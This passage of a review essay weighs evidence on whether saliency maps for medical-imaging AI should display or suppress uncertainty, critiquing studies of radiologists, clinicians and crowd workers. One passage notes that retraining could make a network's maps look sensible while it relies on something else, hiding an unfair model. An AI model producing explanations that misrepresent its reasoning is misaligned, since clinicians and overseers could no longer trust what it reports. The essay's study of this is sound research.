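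The radiologists' comments fit the idea of a second look. Some had found no lesion on a scan, then looked at the map and saw one they had missed, usually a small one. Those comments would apply equally to an ordinary map. The study's most direct support for showing uncertainty is that the radiologists said the uncertainty display helped them separate signal from noise when a map highlighted several areas of the prostate. They also reported that the maps often highlighted prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of a lesion. If every sampled network makes that mistake, the uncertainty display will mark the inflamed area as certain.

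Trombley and colleagues also measured how well the maps agreed with regions marked by radiologists. They divided the area marked by both the map and the radiologists by the area marked by either. Agreement was 61.36% for the ordinary maps (interval 51.45 to 70.41) and 70.24% for the methods with uncertainty (61.22 to 79.36). The radiologists said they preferred maps that matched their own reading. High agreement shows that a map is plausible, but it does not show that the map faithfully reflects how the model reached its output.

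### Different scans and different methods

The intervals around the three F1 scores overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation gives little reason to be confident in one. Assuming the three sets of responses are independent, the 3-point gain from showing uncertainty has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 8-point gain over the scan alone has a margin of about 11. The real margins may be wider, because 40 answers about the same four scans provide less information than answers about 40 different scans. The researchers do not explain how they calculated the intervals, and they describe the study as a pilot that needs a larger sample.

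More responses would not fix the comparison with unaided reading, because the radiologists read different scans with and without a map. The five scans without a map may have been harder. The F1 score also depends on how many of the scans contain a lesion, which the paper does not report for either set. A reader who answered "lesion" every time would score 57 on five scans if two contained a lesion, and 75 if three did. Changing one scan can therefore shift the score by 18 points, over twice the gain in the pilot. This matters especially for readers who tend to raise false alarms, as these radiologists did.

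The comparison between methods probably has the same problem. All ten radiologists read the same 24 scans in random order, and each scan came with a map from one method. Trombley and colleagues call the design counterbalanced, which normally means a scan appears with BayLIME for some readers and with CXPlain for others. But they don't describe rotating the methods this way, and ten radiologists would not divide evenly among six methods. If each scan always came with the same method, BayLIME's lead comes from four scans, and any method might have come first with those four.

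Even a perfect rotation would not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, because the radiologists never saw the same method with and without it. They saw BayLIME, BLRP, CXPlain and DistDeepSHAP with uncertainty, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients without it. The 3-point difference could come from the uncertainty display or from better maps. BayLIME makes the second explanation quite likely, because Zhao and colleagues designed it mainly to make LIME's maps steadier, and the radiologists praised it for often showing where the lesion was. Its success may be an argument for reducing uncertainty rather than showing it. A cleaner test would give all the radiologists the same maps of the same scans and show the uncertainty to only half of them.

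The pilot also did not measure reliance. The researchers withheld the network's answer, so the radiologists had no advice to accept or reject. They could use the map to search for lesions, and the study measured how well they searched. We can't tell from it whether showing uncertainty helps a radiologist overrule a network that reports a lesion where there is none. At its error rate, the network would have misread only about three of the 24 scans, and the paper does not report results for those separately.

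The ratings are also hard to interpret because nobody had told the radiologists what the network's classification was. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map helped them understand the classification, gave them confidence in it and justified it. Presumably they guessed the classification from the map.

| Method | Understanding | Confidence | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 4.00 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
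| BLRP | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.42 |
| DistDeepSHAP | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.14 |
| CXPlain | 3.28 | 3.42 | 3.14 |

These averages fit seven raters, not ten. All twelve are multiples of 1/7, cut off after two decimals. For example, 3.28 is 23/7 and 3.71 is 26/7. Ten people who gave one rating each would produce averages such as 3.3 or 3.7. If each gave four, the averages would be multiples of 0.025, which rules out 3.14 and 3.71. The intervals also suggest seven raters. BayLIME's interval for understanding, 3.50 to 4.49, fits seven people if five gave a 4, one a 3 and one a 5. The paper doesn't mention missing ratings, so it is unclear what happened to the other three radiologists' answers.

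The differences in ratings are tiny. BayLIME's lead over DistDeepSHAP in confidence is three points in total across all seven raters. Trombley and colleagues conclude that the quality radiologists perceive is related to actual quality, since BayLIME came first in both ratings and detection. But that pattern comes from only four methods, and the radiologists' visual preferences didn't match it. They liked BayLIME's visual style least and preferred CXPlain's colour gradient, although CXPlain had the lowest score for understanding and marked many irrelevant areas.

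### Studies of related displays

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the prostate pilot or a larger study in which doctors see how much a saliency map varies. Two other studies are similar, but both concern the confidence of the prediction.

In *The explainability paradox*, Evans and colleagues (2022) surveyed pathologists and other professionals in the field online, in groups of 6 and 25 people. According to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, their tool highlighted the areas of an image that determined whether the model's confidence in its prediction was high or low. About 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, around 10% disagreed, and the rest were undecided. The review rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in every study it covered.

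This result doesn't show that the display worked, although it is popular with advocates of explanations. A tool that reveals low confidence should make people trust some predictions less. If trust simply rose, participants may have liked the tool's openness without becoming more sceptical of its low-confidence predictions.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They asked five medical experts nine questions about images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map of the regions that made the model uncertain, and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The mapping method rebuilds the image from the features the network extracted, and marks regions that it rebuilds badly and that matter to the prediction.

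With only the score, the experts still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing the map, they tended to become more confident when the prediction was right, and less confident when it was wrong and the model was uncertain, as advocates of disclosure hope. But the study had no comparison group. Everyone saw the map after the score and then had to say whether it had changed their mind, and being asked may itself have led some to change it. The experts also did not make a second diagnosis, so the study measured how their confidence changed but not whether they would have overruled the model.

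Three of the nine questions covered the most dangerous case, in which the model was wrong but had a low uncertainty score. The map had a mixed effect on these questions, and in four of the 15 responses it made an expert more confident in the wrong prediction. Each time, the expert said this was because the map had highlighted the features they were unsure about themselves.

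## The case for reducing the uncertainty instead

Some people dislike uncertainty so much that they ignore it, deny it or put off deciding until they know more. Extra marks on a map also take time to read. Researchers who raise these points would rather make the explanation rely less on unreliable evidence, instead of showing an unreliable explanation with error bars.

Part of the case is uncontroversial, since more computation can make a LIME map more stable with no drawback for the user. The dispute is about variation that more computation cannot remove, such as error in measuring the input.

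In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compared displaying this kind of uncertainty with reducing it. They cite research in which even data scientists and clinicians, who work with uncertain evidence every day, try to reduce uncertainty. They also cite an experiment by Lim and Dey in which displaying high uncertainty lowered people's trust even when the system behaved correctly.

### Four ways to explain a wine score

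The participants played quality inspectors at a winery. A system used five chemical readings to predict each wine's score from 0 to 100, and the participants accepted wines they thought deserved more than 50. A bar chart explained each predicted score by showing how many points each reading added to or subtracted from the average of 50. Two of the readings, alcohol and vinegar taint, had a known measurement error.

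The baseline display showed only these points. The "show" display added a ± figure to them, which the researchers computed by varying the uncertain readings within their error many times and recalculating the points each time. The "suppress" display shrank the points for the uncertain readings and shifted some of the difference to the others. A fourth display combined the two, with shrunken points and their smaller ± figures. For one wine, suppression had this effect:

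| Reading | Baseline | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphites | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Total, added to the average of 50 | 52.3 | 52.6 |

The method adapts LIME, which here fits a weighted sum of the readings to the model's outputs for similar wines. Wang and colleagues add a penalty and choose the weights that minimise

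Σ c(x) (f(x) − g(x))² + λ Σ (σ_d w_d)²

The first sum runs over the similar wines. For a wine x, f(x) is the model's output, g(x) is the output of the weighted sum, and c(x) increases with the wine's similarity to the one under inspection. The second sum runs over the readings. The weight of reading d is w_d, its measurement error is σ_d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero for a reading without error.

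With a single reading, the penalty multiplies the reading's weight by S / (S + λσ²), where σ is the reading's error and S measures how much evidence the similar wines provide. For example, if the weight would be 4 without a penalty, S is 100 and λ is 1, an error of 5 lowers the weight to 3.2 and an error of 10 lowers it to 2. With several readings, the weighted sum still has to come close to the model's output, so some of the points lost by the uncertain reading shift to the others.

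### Expected faithfulness

An explanation of this kind is normally faithful if its output for a wine is close to the model's, so that (f(x) − g(x))² is small. Wang and colleagues propose a different measure for uncertain readings. They add random error ε to the readings, feed them to the explanation, and compare the result with the model's output for the original readings:

expected faithfulness distance = average over ε of (f(x) − g(x + ε))²

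A smaller distance between the explanation and the model is better. A simulation with a public dataset of 1,599 red wines tested whether the suppressed explanation with noisy readings came closer to the model than the baseline explanation did without noise. The suppressed explanation came closer more often when the baseline fitted the model poorly. If the penalty was too strong, the distance grew again.

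The measure favours suppression by design. When the errors are independent and average out to zero, the distance for a weighted sum works out as

(f(x) − g(x))² + Σ (σ_d w_d)²

and the second term is the penalty itself, apart from λ. Suppose that a model's score rises by 2 points for each unit of alcohol, and the error in the alcohol reading has a standard deviation of 1. An explanation that reports this exactly has a distance of 0 + 2² = 4. Another explanation halves the effect of alcohol to 1 point and misses the model's score for this wine by 0.5. Its distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so it counts as the more faithful of the two even though it misreports how the model treats alcohol.

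If the true alcohol content differs from the reading, the model's score could change a lot while such an explanation hardly changes. A low expected faithfulness distance therefore doesn't show that the explanation is faithful in the ordinary sense of correctly reporting what the model relied on.

### Twelve interviews

The researchers first interviewed 12 people from a university, 11 of them students, who thought aloud while rating one or two wines with three of the four displays. Some participants liked using the ± figures to trace how an uncertain reading led to an uncertain score. Others became less sure of the score, although the figures only broke down an overall error already on the screen.

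One woman used the ± figures to defend her own opinion. She thought a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its score, but the system had given the taint −0.1 points, with an uncertainty of ±1.0. She used that uncertainty to justify adding a full point to her estimate, and said this made it more accurate. A radiologist could treat a map's uncertain regions the same way, accepting the parts that support her reading and dismissing the rest.

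Most participants appreciated suppression, but some misunderstood it. One expected it to "eliminate the uncertainty" in the two measurements, which it can't do. Another assumed the system had dealt with the uncertain readings and no longer felt a need to pay attention to them. A third objected that suppression had cut the points for alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1, although the reading was far from that of a good wine.

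### The controlled study

The larger study ran online and included 131 crowd workers after exclusions. Each person judged 15 wines under each of two conditions, drawn at random from the four displays and a version without any explanation. In a pilot, many people could not read plots of the full distribution of each attribution, so the main study used plain ± figures.

| | Baseline | Show | Suppress | Both |
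|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (of 15) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Trust (−3 to +3) | 1.35 | no clear change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence (−3 to +3) | 1.22 | no clear change | 1.74 | no clear change |
| Helpfulness (−3 to +3) | 1.86 | no clear change | 2.26 | 2.30 |

Showing the uncertainty made people about 20% slower and brought no measurable benefit. Of the three new displays, only suppression on its own clearly led to more correct decisions than the baseline. Adding the ± figures to the suppressed points did little harm, and Wang and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty once it is small.

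They also measured "decision quality", which is how close a participant's estimate came to the wine's true score. With the "show" display, estimates were off by 8.1 points on average, and both suppressed displays reduced this by 0.8 to 0.9 points. None of the three displays differed clearly from the baseline. The system's own median error was 4.0 points, so people would probably have done better by copying its estimates.

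Participants who copied the system would also have got every accept-or-reject decision right, because the researchers had chosen only wines for which the system was on the correct side of 50. The share of correct decisions is therefore the rate at which people followed correct advice, which was 84% with the baseline, 80% with uncertainty shown and 93% with suppression. Suppression reduced under-reliance, but the study could not measure over-reliance because it contained no wrong advice.

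Users can make more correct decisions overall even if they accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Suppose suppression raised acceptance of wrong advice by 8.6 percentage points, as it did for right advice. The share of correct decisions would rise by about 5 points with a system that is right in 80% of cases, but fall by about 2 points with one that is right in only 36%, as with the flagged chest X-ray findings of Chapagai and colleagues.

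The choice of wines also counted against showing the uncertainty. The scores were only about 2 points from the threshold on average, and in 29 of the 30 cases the range of likely scores crossed it. A wine might score 52 ± 3, where the range covers 90% of the possible values. If the range is right and the model is otherwise accurate, there is about a 14% chance that this wine belongs below the threshold of 50. The system should then be wrong about twice in 15 such wines. In the study it was never wrong, so taking the ± figures seriously could only hurt participants' performance.

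The suppressed displays changed the total score as well as the explanation. The new score had a smaller ± figure, and participants were instructed to base their decisions on the suppressed version. They may have followed the system more because its score looked more certain, regardless of how they interpreted the bars.

The results varied somewhat with participants' tolerance of uncertainty. Before the task, participants rated statements such as "The smallest doubt can stop me from acting." When the uncertainty was shown, the more tolerant half gave estimates that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant half. With the baseline display, the less tolerant half were also much less confident than the more tolerant half (0.64 against 1.81), but suppression raised their confidence to 1.86. This fits the argument from aversion, although the analysis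 was exploratory and each display had only about 26 people in each half. Greater confidence is also a benefit only when the advice is right.

### Higher stakes and expert users

The crowd workers could earn a bonus of at most a dollar with each display, while a radiologist's mistake can kill a patient. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) tested whether higher stakes change how people use AI advice. In the study, 52 lay participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in X-rays of cartoon animals made of blocks, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right for 28 of the 40 images. One group could earn up to £4.50 extra and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other could earn up to £1.50 extra and read that it was mild.

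Johnson expected the high-stakes group to reject more of the wrong advice, partly because of earlier research. That group spent longer on each decision with the AI but followed wrong advice more often than the other group, and was no more accurate overall. Both groups reported the same level of trust in the AI.

This result is fragile. With 52 people, the reported effect size (0.27) is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups rated accuracy as equally important, so the story and the bonus may have done little to change how much they cared. The participants saw no explanations, so the experiment can't show how suppression would work under pressure. If the finding holds, a display that makes people follow the system more would be riskier in a hospital, where people would already be more inclined to accept wrong advice, than in the wine task.

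Crowd workers may also be poor stand-ins for doctors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which non-experts tended to trust a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice its mistakes. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues mostly made the opposite mistake of keeping their own answer when the system was right. A display that raises agreement might help doctors like these, but the wine study did not test whether participants could still reject a wrong answer.

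### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Advocates of disclosure can object that suppression changes what the user learns about the model. Suppose a patient moved during an X-ray, blurring the upper lobe of one lung, and a network reports a lesion based mainly on that area. An ordinary map marks the upper lobe, so a radiologist can see that the finding depends on a blurred part of the image. If suppression fades the upper lobe and brightens sharper areas, she will probably think the finding has better support than it does and see no reason to take a second look.

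Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suppression may mislead some users into thinking that an uncertain reading hardly affects the model, and they expect it to encourage trust in wrong predictions. They recommend showing the unsuppressed explanation as the main one, adding the suppressed version as a supplement, and reminding users of the difference. Their participants could switch between the two versions by moving the mouse, but the instructions favoured the suppressed one.

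The alternative is to apply the penalty while training the model:

Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ (σ_d a_d)²

Here L is the model's prediction error, y is the true score, and a_d is the contribution of reading d according to integrated gradients. The first sum runs over the training wines, and the penalty applies to each one. The model can lower the penalty only by learning to use the uncertain readings less. A small bar for alcohol then reflects a real change in the model, whereas penalising the explanation instead leaves the model unchanged.

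In the simulation, penalising the explanation did not improve the model's accuracy or reduce its sensitivity to noise. Penalising the model made its predictions steadier, and its accuracy first improved and then worsened as the penalty grew. The second approach takes more computation and requires access to the training process, which a hospital that buys a finished product is unlikely to have. The researchers tested only the explanation penalty with people, because a retrained model would have made different predictions and made the comparison harder to interpret.

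The two approaches also produce nearly the same bar chart. By the researchers' measure, the two kinds of suppressed explanation were more than five times closer to each other than to ordinary explanations. A user who sees a small bar for alcohol can't know whether the model has stopped relying on alcohol or only the explanation has changed, unless the developer tells her.

Even penalizing a model for relying on badly measured pixels could backfire in radiology, because how precisely a feature can be measured has little to do with whether it is a sign of disease. The networks discussed earlier relied on either a lung nodule or a marker identifying the hospital. A patient's breathing can blur the nodule, but the marker is always sharp, so the penalty would push the network away from the nodule and towards the marker.

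σ_d describes the reading, not the network, so a developer concerned about instability under retraining rather than measurement error could base the penalty on the spread of the relevance values across retrained networks instead. In that example, however, the nodule and the marker had the same standard deviation, so the penalty would be equal for both.

### Retraining a network to give steadier maps

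The evidence for reducing uncertainty in actual saliency maps comes from related research on blurred photographs. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) start with a network trained on sharp photographs and compute its Grad-CAM maps. They then train a second network on altered copies, such as blurred ones, to name the object and to produce a map like the one the first network gave for the sharp original. The training minimises the sum of the label error, a multiple of the difference between the two maps, and a term for estimating how strong the alteration is.

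The new method improved both the maps and the accuracy of the labels. Ordinary retraining on blurred images improved the maps much less. For photographs from wearable cameras, it raised the maps' similarity to the sharp-image maps by less than 44%, compared with up to 229% for the new method.

In one study, 155 crowd workers tried to identify objects in photographs with the help of a map. When the photographs were slightly blurred, they chose the wrong label in 18.2% of cases with an ordinary, distorted map and in 9.5% with a map from the retrained network. The margin of error on this difference is about 9 percentage points by a rough calculation, so the true gain could be small. When the blur was strong, about 20% of answers were wrong whichever map people saw, but they still rated the retrained network's maps as more helpful (0.60 against −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3).

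The maps seem to have helped by showing participants where to look. One participant recognised a church only after the map had marked its steeple. This is more like the searching radiologists did in the prostate pilot than like deciding whether to overrule a model. The study also doesn't report separate results for labels the network got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the distorted maps correctly reflect the reasoning of an ordinary network. If the map highlights a man's body when such a network labels a blurred photograph "fish", it reveals a real weakness in the network. Retraining is a legitimate remedy if the network then relies on the fish, and the gain in accuracy suggests that it does, at least in part. But a developer could use the same technique to train a network whose maps look sensible while it relies on something else. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could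 make an unfair model appear fair.

The method also assumes that the maps for sharp images are right. If the first network relied on a hospital marker in sharp X-rays, the second would learn to highlight it in blurred ones too, and the marker would appear in every map.

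## The case that saliency maps seldom improve decisions

Sceptics doubt that improving a saliency map, whether by showing its uncertainty or by reducing it, would lead to better decisions. If a radiologist makes the same decisions with a map as without one, she gains little from knowing which parts of it are stable.

This argument overlooks that ordinary maps may fail to help because they look equally certain everywhere, a problem that showing their uncertainty could fix. To rule this out, sceptics need evidence that people also fail to act on maps that contain an obvious warning. Two experiments have looked for such evidence, one with hospital clinicians in 2023 and one with crowd workers in 2020.

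### A good map that changes nothing

Researchers can measure explanation quality without asking anyone to make a decision. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the usual tests, including fidelity (how closely a simplified explanatory model reproduces the original model's predictions) and stability (whether similar inputs receive the same explanation). For medical images, researchers also measure how much the saliency map overlaps with the lesion.

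Explanation usefulness can only be measured with people:

usefulness = accuracy with the model's answer and the map − accuracy with the model's answer alone

The last term matters because a comparison with unaided reading would credit the map with whatever people gained from the answer itself.

Suppose a radiologist must decide whether a lung nodule covering 400 pixels of a scan is malignant. A model classifies it as malignant, and the saliency map marks 500 pixels, 360 of them on the nodule. The nodule and the map together cover 540 pixels, so the overlap, measured as in the prostate pilot, is 360/540, or 0.67. This is about the same as the overlap in the pilot.

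But the radiologist already knew where the nodule was. The map could look the same if the nodule were benign and the model had misjudged it, so it gives her no reason to accept or reject the model's answer. If she judges 85 of 100 such nodules correctly with the answer alone, she will probably judge about 85 correctly with the map too. The map's usefulness would then be zero, even if a developer raised the overlap to 0.9 or added a display showing that every retrained network marks the same spot.

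The same map could have been very useful if she had overlooked the nodule. A map can also help despite scoring badly on overlap. For example, the one that marks a chest drain instead of the collapsed lung reveals that the model is bad.

Few researchers check whether explanation methods are useful. Stefanowski cites a survey of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5% of which explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in any depth.

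### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

The broadest medical evidence comes from Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They reviewed 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. In 37 of these, the explanations were saliency maps or other methods that assign importance to parts of the input. Almost two thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer. For each outcome, the reviewers counted how many studies found a good or a bad effect:

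| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Rated clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Although 23 of 34 studies found better decisions, some of them compared clinicians who had both the AI's answer and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the explanation's effect can't be separated from the answer's. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues as a positive result. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases alone, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a saliency map. The map therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 6 percentage points gained, and that 0.8-point difference was not statistically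 significant.

That gain amounts to about seven of the 875 decisions. The reviewers also report that 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the map were wrong. If there were only two possible grades, these figures imply that the maps changed about 18 decisions, improving 12 or 13 and worsening 5 or 6. In nearly all cases, the surgeons had decided before they saw the map.

A simple count also gives a study with four radiologists the same weight as one with 45 physicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and eight at low risk (their ratings add up to 52, one more than the number of studies). Saliency maps do worse in the more rigorous studies. In a breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians were less accurate when the AI's answer came with more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, than with the simplest version. Carlile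 and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians a model with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work with suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The model's answers apparently had no effect either, so this result is weak evidence about the maps in particular.

The safety figures matter most for appropriate reliance, and only six studies measured them directly. The two positive results came from displays designed to make clinicians deliberate, one by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the system 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

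Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. The review left this larger experiment out of its main count because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Instability can't explain this result, since no network computed the maps. Making computed maps as stable as hand-designed ones might therefore not help radiologists reject wrong suggestions.

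The review also covers a 2024 study by Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, from the group behind the prostate pilot. They again worked with ten radiologists and included several of the pilot's methods that can express uncertainty. The radiologists rated every method poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Error bars can't correct a misplaced map, but they could warn a radiologist about it, though only if misplaced maps also tend to vary more.

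Research on trust is just as divided. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers ten studies, some of which used patient records rather than images. Explanations raised trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the remaining two, both by Naiseh and colleagues, the effect depended on the explanation. In one of these, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept a chemotherapy recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Participants also skipped long or repetitive explanations, which is a risk for any display that adds uncertainty to a saliency map.

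### Differences between clinicians

A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians had to judge by eye instead of taking measurements as they normally would. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third.

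The explanation was more than a plain saliency map, which Nicolson and colleagues criticize for showing which parts of an image a model used but not what it detected there. Their model compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images, on the principle that "this looks like that". The clinicians saw the matching parts marked with heatmaps.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

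Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate with explanations, and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days more accurate to 4.6 days less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues tested the difference as if different clinicians had taken part in the two stages, which makes a real effect harder to detect. But comparing each clinician's own errors leads to the same conclusion, because the average gain of 1.4 days has a margin of error of about 3 days. The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

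The average hides opposite changes in two clinicians. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Both seem to have changed how much they followed the model in general, which helped one and hurt the other because the model was usually more accurate than they were. Neither change is evidence that the clinician had learned when to follow the model.

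To measure that, the researchers had to define appropriate reliance for numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right or wrong. They count a person as relying on the model if her second estimate is closer to the model's than her first was. Her reliance is appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than her first, and over-reliance if it was not. If the model was more accurate but she does not move closer to it, they count this as under-reliance.

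For example, suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a sonographer first estimates 230 days, and the model estimates 210. If she moves to 220, that counts as appropriate reliance. If the model had estimated 160, any move towards it would count as over-reliance, even a move to 200, because the model was off by 40 days and she was off by only 30. The measure therefore assesses whether she had good reason to move, not whether her estimate became more accurate.

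By this definition, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their trust did not change significantly either, although agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

The clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to decide in advance which staff should see explanations. However, with only ten participants, the study could have missed all but very strong predictors.

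### When the model is wrong

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, and a model suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. It was right in 70% of cases.

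Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from faithfulness, and also from whether the suggestion was right. A model can wrongly suggest pneumonia while the map marks a real abnormality in the lung. The two judgements combine in four ways:

| Clinical content of the explanation | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
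|---|---|---|
| Rated in the better half | Supports a right answer | Supports a wrong answer |
| Rated in the worse half | Casts doubt on a right answer | Helps reveal the mistake |

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but differences emerged when the researchers separated the combinations. In the two where explanations point people the wrong way (bottom left and top right), saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. In the other two, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the suggestion alone, though the paper elsewhere gives 4.3. Accuracy with both was also 4.5 points higher than with the map alone, so the map by itself can have added at most about 2 points.

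This makes it harder to improve decisions by improving maps. A map with better clinical content helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. A doctor who needs help judging whether the model's suggestion is right can't tell whether the map is helping or misleading her.

Saliency maps may work somewhat better in everyday use than in this experiment. Wrong suggestions tended to come with worse explanations, so helpful combinations of the two should be more common than misleading ones. Kayser and colleagues selected cases to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, which probably made misleading combinations more frequent than they would be in a hospital. They also made many comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

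Saliency maps were at least safer than written explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points more accurate with a map than with text. Yet they liked the written explanations best and ranked saliency maps last on average, slightly behind no explanation. They also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the model was the same. A developer who chose the display doctors preferred would have picked the one that led to the most over-reliance.

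A single wrong suggestion is hard to spot, but a model that keeps making the same mistake for the same reason should be easier to notice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice such a model. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

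Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs.

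Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the loss in clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could be anything from a small additional loss to recovering nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy. Even with the heatmaps, clinicians were 9.1 points less accurate than without any AI.

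Here the maps did contain an obvious warning, since anyone who knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs could in principle have seen that a map highlighting the bones was suspicious. Uncertainty information probably would not have made the warning clearer. If a hospital retrained the model several times on the same biased data, every copy would probably learn to use bone density, and the display would mark the bones as certain.

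Advocates of disclosure can reply that each clinician saw the biased model only three times. A clinician who used it every day might notice that it kept marking bones. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, and none of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on a model.

### Random maps and technical scores

An earlier experiment with lay people raised the same doubt. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most of them first saw a neural network's estimate, and some also saw a saliency map. Some maps came from the network that had made the estimate. Others came from a different network, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age, so they often marked the background. The rest were random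 patterns near the edge of the photograph.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) | How reasonable and clear the map seemed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Estimate | 8.4 | – |
| Estimate and genuine map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and map from the other network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The estimates helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The faulty maps did not significantly lower trust either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the network's estimates, which measures reliance rather than attitude. People rated even the random maps above the middle of the scale.

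These results do not rule out a modest effect. The study had enough participants to reliably detect a difference of one year, but the difference between genuine and random maps was 0.7 years. The three maps also ranked in the expected order.

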